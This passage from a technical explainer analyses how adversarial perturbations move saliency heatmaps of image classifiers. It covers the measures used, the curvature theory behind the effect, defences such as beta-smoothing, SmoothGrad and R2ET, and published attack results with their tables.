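| Fashion-MNIST (*k* = 100, *w* = 1) | attack | 0.38 | 0.91 and 0.94 |
| | noise | 0.54 | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| Flower (*k* = 1,000, *w* = 2) | attack | 0.18 | 0.41 and 0.51 |
| | noise | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet (*k* = 1,000, *w* = 3) | attack | 0.05 | 0.28 and 0.32 |
| | noise | 0.31 | 0.85 |

The objection holds for noise. By top-k overlap, noise displaced more than two thirds of the important pixels on ImageNet, but most of them landed within three pixels of an old one. The objection also seems to hold for the attack on Fashion-MNIST. On ImageNet, however, the attack left about 70% of the top pixels more than three pixels from any old one. Local shifts therefore explain only a modest part of the attack's effect there, and heatmaps of large photographs remain fragile under the more lenient measure.

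LENS can also be too lenient. With *w* = 3, each of the 1,000 top pixels has a window of 49 pixels. If the top pixels were scattered at random, their windows would cover about 60% of an ImageNet picture and over 90% of a Flower picture, so an unrelated heatmap could score that high by chance. Real top pixels tend to cluster, which lowers the coverage. But Kamath and colleagues also propose a variant that picks top pixels spaced apart. This variant raises the ImageNet scores under attack to 0.73 and 0.75, and much of the increase may come from the wider coverage.

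They also surveyed people, showing them a flower and two heatmaps, usually one from the original image and one from a perturbed version. For the example in the main text, they report that 70% of the answers agreed with LENS and 30% with top-k overlap. However, agreement with LENS included the answer "both explain the image well, but are dissimilar", even though anyone who chose it had noticed a difference. It also included the answer that only the perturbed map explained the image well. The survey therefore shows that many people still accept a perturbed heatmap as an explanation, but not that they see the two maps as alike. The results don't follow the LENS score either, since "agreement with LENS" rose to 81% in a second example where LENS was only 0.52, compared with 0.93 in the first.

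### Why summed absolute change levels off

Write $h$ for the original heatmap and $h'$ for the new one. The difference at a pixel can't exceed the two scores added together, ignoring signs. If both maps have the same total, then

$$\sum|h'-h| \;\le\; \sum|h'| + \sum|h| \;=\; 2\sum|h|$$

and the summed absolute change can't exceed 200%. When all scores are positive or zero, it reaches 200% only if no pixel has a score above zero in both maps.

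A curve of this measure against the perturbation budget must therefore flatten, even if the heatmap keeps moving. Suppose the whole score lies evenly on a bar four pixels wide and the bar slides sideways:

| Slide in pixels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed absolute change | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% | 200% |
| Displacement of the centre | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

Once the bar has left its old position, moving it further doesn't increase the percentage. The percentage levels off much lower for maps with widely spread scores. For example, if every score in two unrelated maps is a random number between 0 and 1, the average difference is a third and the average score is a half. An attack that completely scrambled such a map would therefore have an expected change of only about 67%, which would look moderate.

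The 200% limit holds only if the two heatmaps have the same total. A perturbation that doubles every score produces a change of 100%, though the heatmap looks identical once its colours are rescaled. Pesce and colleagues use this percentage for an attack that blends parts of another picture into the original. The highest value in their DeepLIFT SHAP results is 188.8%, for a vision transformer, but 200% is not a strict ceiling for their figures because their definition does not require equal totals. Their curves flatten as they blend in more pixels, which they attribute to the later pixels being less representative of the other picture. That may be right, but the measure would tend to flatten anyway.

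### Dividing by the size of the perturbation

Some measures combine heatmap change and perturbation size in one number. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate, which is the largest ratio of the two among all pictures within some radius *r* of the original:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \frac{\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2}{\|x'-x\|_2}$$

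They used a radius of 0.1 and searched for the worst case with up to 200 evaluations per input (40 for the slower methods). *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the same ratio, with the recommended radius of 0.1 and 30 sampled neighbours. Any such search can only underestimate the true maximum. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so sampling 30 random neighbours shows the effect of noise but gives very little information about the worst an attacker could do.

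Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value of the ratio is ideal everywhere, and they use it only to compare heatmap methods. The heatmaps being compared must be on the same scale, because doubling every score in a heatmap doubles the ratio.

The ratio describes the whole relation only if heatmap change grows in proportion to the perturbation. Suppose perturbations of size 1, 2, 4 and 8 change a heatmap by 30, 50, 70 and 80. The ratios are 30, 25, 17.5 and 10, so the estimate is the largest, 30, which comes from the smallest perturbation. A second heatmap that changes by 30 for every unit also gets an estimate of 30, but at size 8 it has changed by 240, three times as much as the first. If a heatmap jumps abruptly at some point, the ratio grows without limit as the pictures on either side of the jump get closer together. For studying the trade-off with visibility, a curve of heatmap change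 at each perturbation budget is more useful than the largest ratio.

### Why every measure needs a noise baseline

Almost any change to a picture, even a random one, alters its heatmap a little. An attack's score therefore combines the effect of disturbing the picture at all with the effect of choosing the perturbation well. To separate the two, researchers also measure how much random noise of comparable size changes the heatmap. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raise or lower each pixel by exactly ε, the attack's budget. At ε = 8, the top 1,000 pixels in the heatmaps before and after this noise overlapped by less than 30% on average. In one of the weakest settings that Pesce and colleagues tested, Gaussian noise changed the heatmap by 15.1%, more than the 11.5% change from their attack.

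The score for two unrelated maps also depends on the measure and the picture. Their Spearman correlation is about 0. Their expected top-k overlap is *k* divided by the number of pixels, which is 2% for the ImageNet pictures in the table above and 13% for Fashion-MNIST.

Some heatmaps change without any adversarial perturbation. LIME, for example, alters random parts of an image and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) show that two runs of LIME on the same image gave two different heatmaps. For methods like this, researchers also need to measure the change between repeated runs on the original image.

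Noise can also change the label, so it is a poor baseline for an attack that keeps the label. In an example that Kiourti, Singh and colleagues give in *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies when random noise was up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when it was up to 0.06. They propose comparing heatmaps only between pictures that are close to each other and get nearly the same score for the predicted class. Otherwise, they argue, the heatmap may change because the network is sensitive to the perturbation rather than because the heatmap method is weak.

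## Why a small change to an image can move its heatmap

A gradient map shows how strongly a class score responds to each pixel in one particular image. In a slightly different image, the responses can differ even if the score is the same. How fast they change depends on the second derivatives of the score.

### The first-order rule

Suppose the derivative of the truck score with respect to one pixel is 0.5, and this derivative grows by 2 for every unit of extra brightness. If the pixel gets brighter by 0.03, the derivative rises to about 0.5 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.56. A brighter pixel can also change the derivatives of other pixels, so a full account needs a second derivative for every pair of pixels. The Hessian, written $H$, is the square table of all these numbers. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the derivative for pixel *i* changes as pixel *j* gets brighter. Adding up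 the effects of all the pixels gives

$$\nabla_x S(x+\delta) - \nabla_x S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where δ is the perturbation. Ghorbani and colleagues base their analysis of fragile heatmaps on this rule. It treats $H$ as constant, so it is accurate only for perturbations too small to change the second derivatives themselves. Within that range, doubling the perturbation doubles the change in the map.

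Many image classifiers consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. A ReLU's derivative is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at zero, where it doesn't exist. In a ReLU network, $H$ is therefore zero for almost every image. As the image changes, the gradient map stays constant until some unit switches on or off, and then it jumps.

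An attacker can't follow a slope that is zero nearly everywhere. Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues both solved this by replacing ReLU with a rounded version, softplus, while they computed the perturbation. They then tested the finished image on the original network. The formula is

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right)$$

Softplus is almost the same as ReLU when β is large and has a wider, gentler bend when β is small. Its derivative rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its second derivative reaches its maximum of β/4 at the threshold.

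### Networks whose heatmaps can't move

In a linear model, the score is $w^\top x$ and the gradient is the list of weights $w$ for every image. The Hessian is zero, so no perturbation can change the gradient map. Integrated gradients do change with the image, because they multiply each weight by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, each pixel's attribution is proportional to its value, so raising a pixel from 0.50 to 0.53 changes its attribution by 6%. A faint perturbation therefore can't move the focus of the map to another part of the image.

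Ghorbani and colleagues then add a single non-linear unit, so that the score is $g(w^\top x)$, and call this the simplest model whose heatmap an attacker can change. The gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$, and the first-order rule gives the relative change in the score of pixel *i* as

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla_x S)_i} = \frac{w^\top\delta \; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on *i*, so every pixel's score changes by the same factor. For example, if the weights are 3 and 1 and the perturbation halves $g'$ from 0.5 to 0.25, the scores go from 1.5 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.25. The left pixel has 75% of the total both times. Ghorbani and colleagues scale heatmaps to the same total before comparing them, so this model's heatmap can't move by their measure. For its heatmap to move, a model needs at least two units with weights in different proportions.

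The same restriction applies to a more recent derivation in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), which shows that in the one-unit model the gradient changes by at most the largest value of $|g''|$ times $\|w\|^2$ times the length of the perturbation. The bound correctly identifies sharp bends in $g$ and large weights as what makes gradients change, but for a single unit it limits only how much the whole map brightens or fades.

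### A worked example with two pixels

Take a picture with a left pixel $x_1$ and a right pixel $x_2$, and a network with one unit for each:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{softplus}_{100}(x_1 - 0.5) + \mathrm{softplus}_{100}(x_2 - 0.5)$$

Each unit switches on when its pixel is brighter than 0.5. The derivative for each pixel is $1/(1+e^{-100(x_i-0.5)})$.

Suppose the left pixel is 0.515 and the right pixel is 0.485. The derivatives are 0.82 and 0.18, so the heatmap gives 82% to the left pixel and 18% to the right. Swapping the two values changes each pixel by ε = 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. The output is still 0.019 because the two units are identical, but the heatmap is now 18/82.

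The first-order rule correctly predicts the direction of the change but underestimates its size. At the original picture, both pixels have a second derivative of 14.9, so the rule predicts that each first derivative will change by 0.45. Each changes by 0.64, because the second derivative rises to 25 as a pixel crosses the threshold.

At other budgets, the attacker can keep the output at 0.019 by changing one pixel more than the other:

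| Budget ε | Left pixel | Right pixel | Heatmap (left/right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.515 | 0.485 | 82/18 |
| 0.015 | 0.509 | 0.500 | 58/42 |
| 0.03 | 0.485 | 0.515 | 18/82 |
| 0.06 | 0.455 | 0.517 | 1/99 |

A budget of 0.03 takes 64 percentage points away from the left pixel. Doubling the budget takes away only 17 more. By then the left unit is almost off, and darkening its pixel further has little effect. A real network has many units with different thresholds, and some may start to switch after others have finished, so its heatmap may keep moving over a wider range of budgets.

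The change in the heatmap depends just as much on the sharpness of the bend. With β = 10 instead of 100, the same swap changes the heatmap from 54/46 to 46/54. With plain ReLU units, the heatmap goes from 100/0 to 0/100.

### Why large pictures are more exposed

Both pixels in the two-pixel picture started close to their thresholds, but in a large picture an attacker can also switch units that start far from their thresholds, because each unit may add up contributions from thousands of pixels. As with FGSM, changing each pixel by up to ε can shift a unit's input by up to ε times the sum of the unit's absolute weights.

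A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a unit's weights are all equally large and the weight vector has an ℓ2 length of 1, each weight has a size of 1/√150,528, or about 1/388, and the absolute weights add up to about 388. Changing every value by 8/255, with signs that match those of the weights, therefore shifts the unit's input by about 12. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.03. Random noise is therefore a weak stand-in for an attack, even though the two perturbations have the same ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

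The ℓ2 length of the perturbation is also about 12, since it equals ε times the square root of the number of values. For a 32 × 32 colour picture from CIFAR-10, the same ε gives a length of 1.7. Ghorbani and colleagues found that heatmaps of CIFAR-10 pictures were harder to change than those of ImageNet pictures, which is consistent with this explanation. But they used a different network for each dataset, so picture size may not be the only reason.

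The argument assumes that the range over which the network's units switch on and off doesn't widen proportionally as pictures gain pixels. A change of length 12 is large only compared with that range. It is small compared with the picture itself, whose length also grows with the number of pixels and is 194 for a uniform mid-grey picture of this size. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the range stays roughly fixed because preprocessing and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) limit the lengths of pictures and weight vectors.

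In large networks, an attacker can also change the heatmap without changing the label. With one unit, the same perturbation changes both the raw gradient and the output most. Ghorbani and colleagues analyze a layer of several units whose weight vectors are perpendicular to each other. The gradient changes fastest along the weights of a single unit, one that has large weights and an activation function that curves sharply at the current input. The output changes fastest along a mixture of the weights of all the active units. An attacker can therefore perturb the image along the single unit's weights and correct for the modest effect on the output.

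### The surface of equal output

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same mechanism geometrically. All the pictures that give the network the same output form a surface in the space of possible pictures. For the two-pixel network, this surface is a curve through (0.515, 0.485) and (0.485, 0.515). The gradient is perpendicular to the surface. An attack that keeps the output constant moves the picture to another point on the surface, and the gradient there can point in a different direction only if the surface bends in between.

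Their theorem puts a limit on the change. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient at $x$, rescaled to a length of 1 so that overall brightness doesn't count. For two nearby pictures $x$ and $x'$ on the same surface,

$$\|n(x)-n(x')\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(x,x') \;\le\; \beta C\, d_g(x,x')$$

The distance $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path from $x$ to $x'$ along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight line between them. The curvature of the sharpest bend on the nearby surface is $\lambda_{\max}$. A circle with a radius of 0.1, for instance, has a curvature of 10. The parameter β is the sharpness of the softplus units, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights and on how small the gradient gets.

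The proof first bounds the size of the Hessian. The first derivative of softplus never exceeds 1 and its second derivative grows with β, so this size is at most β times a number that depends only on the weights. The curvature of the surface is the part of the Hessian that acts along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient, so it is bounded too, provided that the gradient is never shorter than some minimum. Adding up the turning along the path then bounds the total change. Because the gradient's length is the divisor, a heatmap can change most easily where the network hardly responds to any pixel, other things being equal.

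In the two-pixel example, the sharpest curvature along the path is about 27, and the path is 0.045 long, compared with 0.042 for the straight line. The first limit is therefore about 1.2, which is close to the actual change of 1.07 because the curve bends the same way throughout and there is only one path.

A photograph has many more directions, and there the limit can be far above the actual change. If we add a third pixel that the network ignores, an attacker who changes only that pixel doesn't change the heatmap at all, but the limit still grows with every step. A path can also bend one way and then back, so that its changes to the heatmap cancel. Two arrows of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so any limit above 2 is uninformative. For a perturbation of length 12, the limit drops below 2 only if the curvature is less than about 0.16 everywhere nearby. $C$ comes from multiplying the sizes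 of the weights in all the layers, so it can be very large in a deep network.

A smaller β therefore lowers the theorem's upper bound on how far the map can move, but the theorem doesn't predict how far a given attack will move it. In the two-pixel example, cutting β tenfold, from 100 to 10, reduces the change in the rescaled gradient only about sevenfold, from 1.07 to 0.15. Ghorbani and colleagues derive a similar bound from the weights of each layer and call it suggestive rather than conclusive, since such bounds are rarely tight.

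### Smoothing the heatmap and leaving the classifier alone

Dombrowski and colleagues used the theorem to design a defence called β-smoothing. The original network still assigns the label, but a copy with softplus units and a small β produces the heatmap. They found that a β of about 1 works well.

SmoothGrad, an older method by Daniel Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient maps of many copies of the picture, each with random noise added. For a network with a single ReLU layer, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging over suitable bell-shaped noise gives exactly the softplus map. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.7/β if the weight vector has length 1. In a ReLU version of the two-pixel network, noise of about 0.17 would therefore turn the 100/0 heatmap into roughly 54/46, because the left pixel is only 0.015 above its threshold and its unit is on in just over half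 of the noisy copies. There is no such proof for deeper networks, though the two kinds of map look similar.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested both methods on images that they had already manipulated to give false heatmaps. As they lowered β, the original heatmap reappeared, and they report that this worked for all six heatmap methods they studied. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

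That test is too easy for the defender, because the attacker had aimed at the unsmoothed map. They also ran 100 attacks aimed at the smoothed maps, with β at 0.8. These attacks ended further from their target heatmaps than before, and their perturbations were as visible or slightly more visible. SmoothGrad resisted about as well, but it needs one pass through the network for each noisy copy of the image, typically 10 to 50, while β-smoothing needs only one.

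Longer attacks on the β-smoothed maps might have closed part of the gap, however. For five of the six heatmap methods, these attacks ran for 500 steps or fewer, while most of the attacks on unsmoothed maps ran for 1,500.

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, object that β-smoothing defeats the purpose of an explanation because it explains a different network from the one that made the decision. In the two-pixel example, setting β = 10 changes the network's output from 0.019 to 0.139, and the heatmap becomes a 54/46 split even though the original network responds more than four times as strongly to the left pixel. SmoothGrad weakens this objection because it produces the same map in the single-layer case without altering the network. A smoothed map can therefore fairly describe how the original network behaves over a neighbourhood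 of pictures, even though it is a poor description of the network's response at one exact picture.

Rieger and Hansen's defence is to average the heatmaps of several methods. They combined LRP, the gradient map and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network. They observed that an attack aimed at guided backpropagation affected the LRP map much less. If an attack changes only one of three maps, the average changes by only a third as much. They also tested attacks on the average itself, with an attacker who knew the network, the methods and the proportions of the mix. Over 100 images, the average resisted these attacks better than any single method did.

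They also prove that the average map has a smaller error than the typical single map. This is true of any average, and it requires a correct heatmap to measure the error against. The proof doesn't show that the average has a smaller error than the best of the averaged methods, so the case for this defence depends on the experiments.

### Training for a stable ranking

One can train the network so that its heatmaps move less, instead of smoothing them afterwards. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) train for stability in the list of the most important pixels. They argue that a small Hessian isn't enough to keep the list stable, because the list also depends on how close the scores are. Pixels with scores of 0.50 and 0.49 swap places after a tiny change, while pixels with scores of 0.50 and 0.20 swap only after a much larger one.

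Their measure, called thickness, is the average gap between the scores of two pixels as the picture moves in a straight line from the original to the perturbed version. For a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε, they give it a lower limit of

$$\big(I_i(x)-I_j(x)\big) - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x)-H_j(x)\|_2$$

where $I_i$ is the score of pixel *i* and $H_i$ is its row of the Hessian. Training can raise this limit by widening the gap or by shrinking the second derivatives, and their method, R2ET, rewards the network for doing both. This avoids the usual approach of searching for a new worst-case perturbation at every training step.

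The limit is only approximate, because it uses the second derivatives at the original picture and ignores how they change as the picture changes. In the two-pixel example, it puts the average gap for the swap at 0.19 or more. The true average is 0, because the left pixel's lead in the first half of the change exactly cancels its deficit in the second half. The formula can still be useful as a training target, but it isn't a strict guarantee for a network whose output bends sharply.

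Chen and colleagues then attacked the rankings of networks trained in different ways. The table gives the top-50 overlap after the attack, in percent, for networks that compare two handwritten digits (MNIST) and for image classifiers (CIFAR-10).

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0 | 66.5 |
| Softplus units instead of ReLU | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| Penalty on the Hessian only | 85.2 | 77.1 |
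| Wider gaps only | 82.8 | 67.3 |
| Wider gaps only, for pairs near the cut-off | 81.6 | 77.7 |
| R2ET (both) | 85.7 | 75.0 |
| R2ET for pairs near the cut-off | 85.3 | 78.0 |

For images, penalizing the Hessian alone produces nearly all of the improvement in overlap, and the best version of R2ET adds less than one percentage point. Most of the support for the claim that a small Hessian isn't enough comes from other kinds of data. On a table of bank customers, the same penalty lowered the overlap from 83.0% to 78.4%, while widening the gaps raised it to 100%.

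Softplus units helped surprisingly little here, given that β-smoothing had worked well. This may be because training can undo the smoothing. Doubling the weights that feed a softplus unit sharpens its bend as much as doubling β does, so a network trained with softplus can learn sharp bends again. β-smoothing avoids this because it changes the units only after training.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the standard defence against wrong labels, trains a network on perturbed pictures. Researchers noticed that it also makes gradient maps sparser, concentrating importance in fewer pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*.

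When ε is small, a perturbation with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change an image's score by at most about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Training against such perturbations therefore pushes this norm down, and penalizing an ℓ1 norm tends to push many entries to zero. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit as the amount of data and the number of units grow and the budget shrinks. The penalty on first derivatives explains why the maps are sparse, but it does not directly limit the second derivatives, which determine how fast the maps change.

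In the first of two tests of heatmap stability, Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to images, kept only the cases where the label stayed the same, and compared the heatmaps using SSIM. Adversarially trained networks had steadier heatmaps than ordinary networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. This test did not involve an attack on the heatmap.

They also computed relative output stability, which divides the relative change in the heatmap by the change in the class scores and takes the largest ratio among nearby pictures with the same label. A high value means the heatmap changes a lot while the scores barely change. By this measure, adversarial training made gradient maps less stable. The table also shows the effect of their proposed remedy, which slightly blurs the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training.

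| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With Gaussian blur | With median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 | 10.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 | 2.55 |

Adversarial training raised the ratio by 19%, 9% and 5%. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which heatmaps get steadier against changes in the picture but can still fluctuate when the output hardly changes. A milder interpretation is possible, because the ratio also rises if the class scores get steadier. Halving every class score would double the ratio without changing any label or normalised heatmap. Lunk and colleagues found that adversarial training does shrink the gradients, so a small perturbation changes the class scores less. Using the relative change in the heatmap adds another distortion, since it divides by the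 heatmap's original scores, many of which are close to zero in a sparse map.

So the higher ratios don't show that a perturbation of a given size moves the heatmap further. The comparison under noise is more relevant to the trade-off between heatmap change and visibility, and adversarial training helped there. Blurring the feature maps also improved the results under noise. The Gaussian blur lowered the output-based ratio only part of the way towards its level under ordinary training, while the median filter lowered it below that level on two of the three datasets.

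Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unperturbed pictures from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%, and to 66.6% with the Gaussian blur. β-smoothing and SmoothGrad don't lower accuracy, because the original network still assigns every label.

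## How heatmaps change as the perturbation grows

The curvature bound limits how far a heatmap can move. The actual movement at a given perturbation budget has to be measured in experiments, and it depends heavily on how the experimenter builds the perturbation.

### Three searches under one budget

Ghorbani and colleagues wrote the attacker's task as a maximisation with two constraints:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{label}(x+\delta)=\mathrm{label}(x)$$

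Here $h$ is the heatmap and $D$ measures how much it changes. Their 2017 paper describes three attacks that share one procedure and differ only in $D$. The top-k attack lowers the combined share of the total score held by the *k* highest-scoring pixels of the original heatmap. The centre-of-mass attack moves the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position. The targeted attack, which they used on the truck, raises the share of the total score held by a region the attacker picks in advance.

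The five-by-five map from the comparison of measures, with its ridge in the third column, shows what each attack rewards. The scores in each row add up to 20. The third column has 12 of those 20 points at first, 3 after the one-pixel shift and 0 after the ridge moves to the edge. In this example, the targeted attack aims at the fifth column.

| Attack and what it measures | Original | Shifted one pixel | Ridge moved to the edge |
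|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5: share left in column 3, the original top five pixels | 60% | 15% | 0% |
| Centre of mass: displacement | 0 | 1.0 pixel | 1.2 pixels |
| Targeted: share in column 5 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

The top-k attack lowers a share rather than the top-k overlap itself because the share falls smoothly. The overlap changes only when a pixel crosses the cut-off, so it can't guide a search.

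Each attack searches in the same small steps as the truck attack. Since $D$ doesn't refer to the label, the label matters only at the end, when the algorithm discards every image whose label has changed.

Every perturbation that fits a budget of 4 also fits a budget of 8, so the largest achievable $D$ can't fall as the budget grows. The $D$ found by a real search may still fall, because the search can miss the maximum. Measures of heatmap change other than the $D$ being maximised may also fall. For example, an attack that moves the heatmap's centre further could leave more of the top pixels in place.

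Ghorbani and colleagues ran the top-k and centre attacks on gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, using 512 ImageNet photos that SqueezeNet classified correctly and perturbation budgets up to 8. The predicted labels stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed. Both attacks changed the heatmaps far more than random noise did, as measured by rank correlation and top-1,000 overlap. Integrated gradients were the most robust on these measures and on displacement of the heatmap's centre. A smaller test on 100 photos extended the attack to Deep Taylor Decomposition, a method related to LRP that doesn't use the gradient directly.

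### How much of the change is noise

In that experiment, the random-noise baseline at ε = 8 displaced more than 700 of the 1,000 most important pixels on average with each of the three heatmap methods.

The remaining overlap was less than 30%, so even the best possible attack could lower it by less than 30 points more. In the later ImageNet test by Kamath and colleagues, noise alone lowered the overlap by 69 points and the top-k attack lowered it by 95. A curve of top-1,000 overlap against ε therefore mostly shows how easily fine-grained heatmaps are scrambled, and only secondarily how good the attack is.

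The noise left the overall shape of the maps intact, though, whereas the centre attack moved most of the score elsewhere. Someone looking at the heatmap of a dog would probably still see a dog-shaped patch after the noise, made up of different pixels. The curve showing the displacement of the centre is more relevant to an attacker who wants to mislead a reader, because noise changes that displacement little.

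Random noise harms some kinds of explanation more than others. Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a decision by identifying the training images that affected it most, and there most of the change came from the attack rather than from noise. On 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, random noise with ε of about 10 still left a rank correlation of 0.8 between the old and new rankings of training images. A designed perturbation at ε = 8 left only two of the original top five images in the top five.

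### Copying a heatmap with no limit on size

Dombrowski and colleagues set a harder goal in 2019. They wanted the heatmap of one picture to look like the heatmap of another, such as a dog photo with the explanation of a cat. Their attack minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x')-h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2$$

where $h^t$ is the target heatmap and $g$ is the network's output. The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target. The second keeps the whole output close to the original, which is stricter than keeping the label, and γ sets the balance between the two. After each step, the algorithm clamps the pixels so that they still form a valid image.

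Their experiments use very large weights, 10¹¹ for the heatmap term and 10⁶ for the other term. Much of this is due to scale. If the scores of a heatmap with 50,176 pixels add up to 1, the average score is about 0.00002. A difference of that size, squared, is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and multiplying it by 10¹¹ gives about 40.

Dombrowski and colleagues list a small perturbation as one of three properties a manipulated image should have, but nothing in their loss enforces it. They set no limit ε on the perturbation's size and no penalty for moving away from the original image. Their supplement describes the second weight as applying to "the images", which would make it a size penalty, but this doesn't match the loss they give. In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) reused the same two weights for ImageNet and applied the second to the output.

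Clamping to a valid image doesn't keep the perturbation small, since an all-white picture is also valid. The number of steps doesn't limit it much either. For gradient maps on VGG-16, the attack ran for 1,500 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. Even an optimiser that moved each pixel by at most the learning rate per step could move it by 1.5 in total, which is more than the full range from black (0) to white (1).

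The remaining factors are the starting point and the difficulty of the target. The search starts from the original picture and changes it little once the heatmap matches the target, so it tends to stop near the original if there is a good match nearby. But nothing in the search moves the picture back towards the original, so the result isn't necessarily the least visible change that produces that heatmap.

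When the perturbation budget is fixed, a heatmap that resists the attack changes less, but without a budget, the resistance can lead to a larger perturbation instead. This may have happened in the attacks on β-smoothed maps, where the manipulated heatmaps ended further from their targets and the perturbations were also slightly more visible in some cases.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested six heatmap methods on VGG-16, using 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images for each. The manipulated heatmaps closely resembled their targets, and the manipulated images the originals, as measured by SSIM, Pearson correlation and mean squared error. Every image kept its label, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. They found comparable results on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, although the AlexNet attack used 4,000 steps.

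They judged visibility by these scores and their own inspection, and put all the images online for others to check. The experiment therefore shows that an image close to the original, by standard similarity scores, can produce a faithful copy of a false heatmap. It can't show how the quality of the copy depends on the size of the perturbation, because each attack yields a single finished image. Their supplement plots both errors as the search proceeds, which comes closer to a trade-off curve. But an image from halfway through a search isn't the best one possible at that distance, so the plot can make the trade-off look worse than it is.

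Tamam and colleagues showed that an attacker can do something similar without access to the network's gradients. Their method, AttaXAI, adds random perturbations to the picture, scores each result with the same two terms, and shifts the picture towards the perturbations that scored best. It needs only the system's output and heatmap, and uses up to 50,000 queries per picture. They describe the perturbations as usually unnoticeable, but their objective has no term for perturbation size either.

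### Blending in parts of another picture

The fullest sweep over perturbation size comes from a quite different attack. Pesce and colleagues published eXIAA in November 2025. It takes one step and doesn't search for a worst case. To attack a photo of a dog, it finds the class that the network considers second most likely, say "cat", and takes a picture that the network classifies as a cat with very high confidence. It then computes that picture's heatmap and selects the pixel values with the highest positive scores. Finally, it blends these values into the dog photo at the same positions:

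$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\bar{x}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the cat picture and α is the blending weight. The other values stay as they were. The setting top-k is the fraction of the positively scored values that the attack blends in.

The blending weight α limits the change in any pixel value to α times the full range, which implies an ε of 7.65 on the 0–255 scale for α = 0.03 and 38.25 for α = 0.15. Changes that large occur only where a black pixel is blended with a white one. If the two images differ by a third of the range at a typical pixel, as two random values would on average, the typical change is about 2.6 levels at α = 0.03 and 12.8 at α = 0.15.

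Pesce and colleagues attacked photos from 500 ImageNet classes and, as a baseline, added Gaussian noise to the same photos. The table gives the summed absolute change in the DeepLIFT SHAP heatmap, in percent, for a top-k of 0.1. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to each other.

| α | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | Difference | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, noise | Difference |
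|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 37.6 | 35.4 | 2.2 | 71.9 | 31.5 | 40.4 |
| 0.06 | 52.8 | 49.9 | 2.9 | 109.3 | 56.3 | 53.0 |
| 0.09 | 63.0 | 59.8 | 3.2 | 130.6 | 73.6 | 57.0 |
| 0.12 | 70.6 | 67.5 | 3.1 | 145.2 | 84.8 | 60.4 |
| 0.15 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 3.0 | 153.7 | 94.5 | 59.2 |

A larger perturbation moved the heatmap further every time, but by less and less. These are the percentage points that each increase of 0.03 in α added:

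| Step in α | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.03 | 37.6 | 35.4 | 71.9 | 31.5 |
| 0.03 to 0.06 | 15.2 | 14.5 | 37.4 | 24.8 |
| 0.06 to 0.09 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| 0.09 to 0.12 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 14.6 | 11.2 |
| 0.12 to 0.15 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 8.5 | 9.7 |

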